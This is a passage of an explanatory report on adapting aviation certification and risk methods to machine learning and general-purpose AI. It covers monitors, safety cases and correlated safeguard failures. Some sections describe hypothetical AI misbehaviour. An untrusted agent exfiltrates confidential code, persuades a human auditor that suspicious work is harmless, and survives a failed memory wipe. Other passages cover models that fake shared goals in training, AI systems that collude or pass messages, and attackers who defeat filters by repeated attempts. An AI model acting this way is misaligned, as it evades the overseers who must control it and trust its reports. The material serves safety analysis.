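| What replaces tracing code to requirements? | Verified requirements for the constituent, its data and its performance | A documented trail from raw data to the installed model, plus verification of data and performance | Requirements for six characteristics, with evidence from the deployed model |
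| What is said about numerical error rates? | Performance thresholds and accepted error; a deployed model is either correct or not | Performance metrics and quantified generalisation bounds | Expected error and a numerical level of confidence |
| Which severity classes are open? | Up to level C, normally major | No level A or B items at first, so normally up to major | Case by case, beginning with low levels such as D, normally minor |
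| May the model learn in service? | No | No, offline training only at first | Not in the first approvals |

The FAA's approach is the closest to the landing calculation in the previous section, because an expected error and a confidence level can go into a fault tree. A generalisation bound can also be used this way if it is tight enough. None of the three sets an error rate for a company's model, so engineers still have to derive one from the hazard.

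### Approved and pending systems

The best-documented American case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is level D, for minor failure conditions, because it only advises the pilot.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the company can show compliance. This is agreement on a method, not approval of an installation, so it does not prove that existing processes can certify machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present it as proof. The task is also unusually easy to check, because engineers can run the older algorithm to get the right answer for as many test cases as they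 like. They could not do this for a network that finds runways in camera images.

EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. CAPA does not give the system's severity class, but EASA's ceiling would normally limit it to major. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work does not mention an approval, so the certification is best treated as pending.

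Publicity can make other projects look further along than they are. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options, was a finalist in an EASA competition that month, but being a finalist does not mean that EASA has certified it.

### Objections that the rules are too strict

The limit at level C excludes some of the most attractive uses of machine learning, such as guiding a landing in poor visibility without help from other systems. EASA says it has too little operational experience and no accepted assurance techniques for the higher levels, and that it will revisit the limit as techniques improve.

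The number of test hours required supports EASA's position. A large test programme or an existing fleet might supply enough failure-free hours to show that a system meets the limit for a major condition, but showing that it meets the limit for a hazardous condition takes 100 times as many. A company that wanted to go above level C would need some other basis for confidence in its model, and there is no agreement yet on what that should be.

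Researchers have also questioned whether companies can meet the objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and others not at all. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds too little guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the network. EASA generally holds that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. This helps a company certifying a minor function, but it doesn't explain how to verify an objective that has no known test.

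Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that having to certify separately with the FAA and EASA could cost so much that companies would give up on machine learning. They want both agencies to recognise the ED-324/ARP6983 standard when it is finished. The agencies have pledged to cooperate more closely on new technologies, but each has reservations about the standard. EASA was concerned that the standard would arrive too late to support the agency's rulemaking, and wants it to draw on a wide range of real projects.

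### Objections that the rules are too loose

The FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. A company could document its data and training perfectly and still produce a network that fails to detect runways too often. At the FAA's August 2025 meeting, the committee said its approach was performance-based, with requirements set at the system level. At level C and below, testing the finished model against a numerical limit is often feasible, so the FAA has good reason to insist on it.

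The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argue in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that people must keep full control in all operations. EASA's proposed Issue 3 conflicts with this position because it explores operations in which the human user may not be present.

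EASA calls its approach human-centred, but says that just placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the person to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and a way to override the system. The 737 MAX crashes support this view, because both crews had a switch that could stop MCAS.

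## Using the process for general-purpose AI systems

The aviation rules for machine learning cover models that do one job, such as finding a runway, and that stop learning before they enter service. A large language model can write code, answer legal questions and operate a web browser, and its developer may replace it within months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and concludes that the risk methods of nuclear and aerospace engineering have limited use for such systems. Those methods assume that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. Some tasks in the SAE process depend less on that assumption than others.

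### Finding hazards without a list of functions

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) begins with a list of what the aircraft does. Users can keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so nobody can complete such a list for it. Mylius (2025) says in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

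*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from "aspects" of the system instead of functions. An aspect can be a capability, such as planning, an area of knowledge, such as biochemistry, something the system has access to, such as the internet, or a part of society that it could harm. Assessors take one aspect at a time, suppose it is as strong as it could plausibly become while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm would be possible. They can then look at pairs, because knowledge of computer security and access to a company's servers, for example, may be more dangerous together than apart.

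For each aspect, assessors consider both incompetence and competence. An incompetence hazard arises when the system fails at a useful task, as in most rows of an FHA. A competence hazard arises when the system succeeds at something harmful, such as when a language model helps a person plan a fraud. The nearest equivalent in an FHA is a function that operates when nobody wants it to, such as brakes that come on during takeoff, whereas the language model does what the person planning the fraud intended.

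The list of aspects gives assessors a starting point, but it does not make their search for hazards complete. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their most detailed entries as illustrations that assessors must add to, and warn that the examples may lead assessors to think only of similar hazards.

### A hazard analysis of an AI agent

Mylius tried system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions, on an AI agent that does research involving confidential code inside an AI company. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent. The company's safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that reviews the agent's work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut the agent down. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that this arrangement is acceptably safe.

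Mylius listed six losses, such as stolen intellectual property and legal trouble, and drew on a list of 18 hazards. He then traced one hazard, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, to its possible causes. In one scenario, the team notices an attempt to take the code but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent and the security staff have no authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nobody checks. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.

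Aviation engineers would recognise the delayed shutdown as a problem of credit for crew action, like the one on the 737 MAX. The auditor scenario is harder to deal with because it involves a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind, whereas a faulty sensor may confuse a pilot only by accident.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, especially organisational ones. The evidence for this is modest. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is not surprising that a longer analysis added to it. Mylius worked from a published description, not a company's real system, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

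He also answers the objection that STPA takes too much work. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers spent five months on it part-time and found defects. According to Google, knowing about these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is better evidence of how much work STPA takes than of its value for AI.

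### Estimating the probability of a chain of events

In the SAE process, engineers next work out which combinations of failures could cause each hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace a pathway from an aspect of the system to a harm, working forwards from the aspect and backwards from the harm. The assessors estimate a probability for each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply:

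P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 over the next year. Their product is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Because each probability already takes account of the steps before it, the steps do not have to be independent, as they do for the simple multiplication at an AND gate. The calculation still needs good estimates, because if each could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000.

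For this reason, assessors choose from nine broad bands of likelihood instead of giving an exact figure. The top band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. They also choose one of six levels of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A spreadsheet combines the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. Whoever reads the risk level decides whether to accept the risk, whereas the FAA's table sets the probability allowed for each severity class.

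Evidence for a step can come from tests, theory or expert judgment. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor could use that figure as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use. Assessors have to record their evidence and assumptions. When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and adopt the highest estimate that still seems justified.

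The report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. This prevents averaging from hiding a severe risk, but it doesn't show how risks add up. If an assessment found 50 independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one would happen is about 1 in 20. The highest level would still reflect 1 in 1,000. Aviation's limit per failure condition has the same weakness. But the spreadsheet also produces a table that counts the scenarios in each band, so a reader could add them up.

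Wisakanto and colleagues describe the spreadsheet as an early version in its first user tests, and they accept that the absolute risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. Experts in other high-risk fields liked the spreadsheet's structure, but their approval is not evidence that two teams would reach similar estimates for the same system.

### A numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and calculate expected damage in money. They built nine models, one for each of nine kinds of cyberattack, and applied the general method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model has four factors:

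expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increased each of these four factors by 50%, the expected damage would rise to about $51 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06.

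The researchers first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimated how much AI changes each factor. They measured AI ability with two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts what a given score would mean for each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine models. They gave estimates separately, discussed their differences and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. To produce more estimates, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a distribution of possible damage.

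In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage compared with having no AI. Systems that could reliably do every task in the two tests would raise it considerably further. No single factor explained the increase, and there was no consistent pattern across the models in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more.

These results rely on judgment where aviation engineers would use a failure rate. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. The language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but often much lower estimates of the quantities. They also expressed less uncertainty, but were not necessarily more accurate. The results also have a ceiling, because once AI systems can do every task in a test, the score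 cannot rise further, however much more capable the systems become.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree. The method is already useful for that, because someone who thinks the total is too high has to say which factor is wrong.

### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Many AI developers rely on several imperfect safeguards rather than a single perfect one, much as aircraft designers do. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail with a probability of 0.1, and the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is still 0.1. The actual probability could easily lie between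 these extremes and still be alarming. Under the beta-factor model, if just 1% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all ten, the probability is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times what it would be if all failures were independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

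- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique.
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
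- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table counts the conditions that apply to each technique in Dung and Mai's summary.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
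| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the combined result | 2 |

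Five of the seven conditions threaten all three of the techniques that are easiest to combine with current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation). A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering seem a better pair, because debate might expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering does not depend on honest debaters or on a judge who can follow the argument. The only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. An engineer drawing a fault tree would put that condition in both branches and ask whether it could defeat the two techniques by itself.

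This comparison rests on argument rather than measurement, and some entries are doubtful. Dung and Mai say in their text that deception and collusion could also affect iterated amplification, but their table lists it as unaffected by either. They also count very high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. Nobody has shown that debate works in practice or that developers can combine it with representation engineering. The comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished system, which might fail for different reasons.

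### How often language models make the same mistake

A company might instead have one model check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
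|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A checker bought from another supplier is therefore less independent than it seems, and this may get worse as models improve.

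The questions themselves probably cause some of the agreement. The random baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, but a well-written exam question has one wrong answer that many people choose. Some questions are hard for everyone, just as some inputs are hard for all separately written programs. The errors still coincide, whatever the reason, so this explanation doesn't help a company that relies on the checker.

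The percentages show how often two wrong answers match, not how often a checker is wrong when the first model is, so they are not values of β. Matching errors still do particular harm when one model grades another, because the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. To use a checker in a fault tree, a company would still have to measure how often the checker misses real errors by the model it checks, as with the runway monitor.

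AI systems could also invalidate a claim of independence by communicating with each other, so a common cause analysis for AI would have to look for any channel through which they could pass messages.

### The argument over numerical limits

Aviation engineers design systems to meet a stated limit on the probability of failure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed that AI companies did not seem to have such limits. Companies had instead used a model's capabilities to define when it would be too risky to release. The paper examined how other industries use risk limits, and distinguished between using them to make decisions directly and using them to inform decisions indirectly.

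Murray and colleagues argue for measuring risk itself. When a company tests only for a dangerous capability, it cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they reduce it enough. It also tends to consider each capability separately, although several modest ones together may be enough for an attacker. Murray and colleagues think people could agree more easily on a limit for expected harm than on a limit for test scores, because harm is what people care about. A numerical limit would also let engineers work backwards from the harm they will accept to the error rate allowed for each safeguard, as in the landing example.

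The main argument against using the process for general-purpose AI systems is that nobody can yet estimate their risk well enough. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people are bad at telling one very small probability from another, and that they have nothing to check an estimate against when a rare event has no precedent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the uses and limits of expert estimates in this field remain underexplored. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, a system whose estimated risk is a tenth of the limit could have a true risk ten times the limit. A company that wants to release a product also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

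Mylius argues that expert judgment expressed in words may suit unprecedented events better than numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that a rough range with written reasons is easier to challenge than the word "plausible". They add that a very severe harm can deserve attention even if its probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular system passes.

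A limit also needs a unit, and the FAA's flight hour has no obvious equivalent for AI. If a popular AI model answers a billion requests a day, an error with a probability of one in a billion per request would happen about once a day. A limit per year would avoid this, but regulators would have to decide whether it applied to each model, each company or the whole industry.

Some people believe no probability of the worst outcomes is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues trace this view to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of managing them. Similarly, under the Concorde standard, a low failure rate did not excuse single failures.

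Existing law gives companies few specific requirements to design to. Jackson and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of severe risks but largely leave the method undefined. The code of practice under the AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Companies' own frameworks are also vague about method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 9% for its risk modelling method and found minimal detail on how it determined severity and probability. These reviews suggest that developers have no equivalent of the FAA's table, but companies revise their frameworks often, so an assessor should check the current text.

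For now, numerical estimates seem more useful for comparing two safeguards within the same model than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. An error that affects both safeguards equally largely cancels out when they are compared, but it remains when the total is compared with a fixed limit.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases beside the SAE steps

Developers already do work that resembles parts of the aviation process.

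| SAE step | Nearest practice for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment | Threat modelling in chosen areas, such as cyberattacks | Covers selected dangers instead of working through a list of functions |
| Severity classes and development assurance levels | Capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards | Depend on what the model can do, not only on how bad the result would be |
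| Preliminary system safety assessment | Safeguards planned for each threshold | No overall limit to divide among the safeguards |
| Common cause analysis | Early studies of shared weaknesses | No established procedure |
| System safety assessment | Safety case | Few agreed standards for the evidence |

Capability thresholds have more in common with development assurance levels than with probability limits. In both schemes, a grade determines how much work the company has to do, and nobody converts that work into a probability. But aviation engineers can usually see how bad a failure would be before they build the system, whereas AI developers have to test a finished or partly trained model to find out what it can do. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that such tests give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Someone with more time or a better method may get a dangerous result where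 the testers failed. Boeing made the mistake of relying on a similarly limited test for the 787 battery, a single nail test at a mild temperature.

A safety case has the same purpose as a system safety assessment. Mylius shows how a company could build one from an STPA. The main claim is that the system is safe to use in a stated setting. This claim is supported by claims that each loss and each hazard will not occur. The next levels set out the control actions that prevent the hazards, the ways those actions could go wrong, and the evidence that there is a remedy for each way. If the company changes one safeguard, it can see which claims it has to review.

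Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases for advanced AI. A company may choose a setting that is easy to defend but narrower than the way people will use the system. The claims also depend on each other, so one false claim about what a model cannot do may invalidate the whole argument. An aviation assessment can fail in the same ways, but the regulator checks it against the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic gives some protection against one wrong claim. An assessor could apply that rule to an AI safety case by supposing that each claim in turn is false and asking whether anything else would prevent the harm.

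### Where the comparison breaks down

The SAE process leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. A fault tree with fixed probabilities can represent a pump, which fails at the same rate whether or not engineers have fitted a monitor, but not an attacker who learns and looks for cases the monitor misses. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 100 different requests, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the attacker finds a request that always works and shares it, the filter's average success rate no longer matters. Wisakanto and colleagues extend this concern to the AI itself, which might discover and exploit weaknesses nobody knew about.

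The process also assumes a stable design. An airliner type may fly for decades, and its manufacturer has to assess changes to it, while an AI developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions within weeks. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, to a traditional assessor, this is like modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. They suggest that a company specify in advance which events require a new assessment, such as a major update or the discovery of a new way to misuse the model, and who has to start it.

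Finally, aviation's numbers depend on long service. By the rule used earlier for tests without a failure, three years without a catastrophe would support, with 95% confidence, only a rate below one catastrophe a year, and only if the same system had been in the same use for all three years. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by multiplying the measured failure rates of independent parts. An AI developer can seldom do this, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates, and the safeguards around it may not be independent.

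### Adopting the discipline without the numbers

A company can state its hazards, assumptions and claims of independence without giving any of them a probability. Several of the aviation accidents suggest that much of the benefit of the process comes from stating them. More accurate failure rates would not have exposed the unstated assumption in the 787's battery assessment or the false claim of independence for the DC-10's hydraulics.

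For an AI agent that edits a company's software, the record might look like this invented example.

- **Hazard:** The agent installs a change that exposes customers' data.
- **Safeguards:** A second model reviews every change, and an engineer has to approve any change that it flags.
- **Assumption about people:** The engineer has time to read the change and the authority to reject it. The company tests this by inserting harmful changes on busy days without telling the engineers.
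- **Claim of independence:** The reviewing model does not miss the same problems as the agent. The company tests this on mistakes that the agent has really made, as well as on invented ones.
- **Single failures:** If the reviewing model misses a harmful change, nobody else looks at it. The company therefore adds a limit on which data the agent can reach.
- **Expiry:** The record lapses when the company changes either model, its tools or its permissions.

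Writing down the single failure has already changed the design, although nothing in this record requires a failure rate. The tests will also produce some useful numbers, such as the share of inserted changes that engineers notice, even if nobody can turn them into a probability of disaster.

The drawback is that the company has no obvious stopping point. Wisakanto and colleagues mention a rule from other industries, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. A company judging its own product may stop too early, so the rule works better when an outsider can question the decision. Keeping the record can also become a paperwork exercise. Mylius cites a lesson from the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, that a safety case should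 lead to action.

Mylius proposes a trial to test whether the discipline is worth the effort. One or two people at an AI company would learn STPA, which he expects would take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety. They would apply it to a single danger, using information from the staff who know the system best. The company would record the time spent and compare the results with the hazards its existing methods had found. If the new findings were serious enough, it would extend the work to other dangers.
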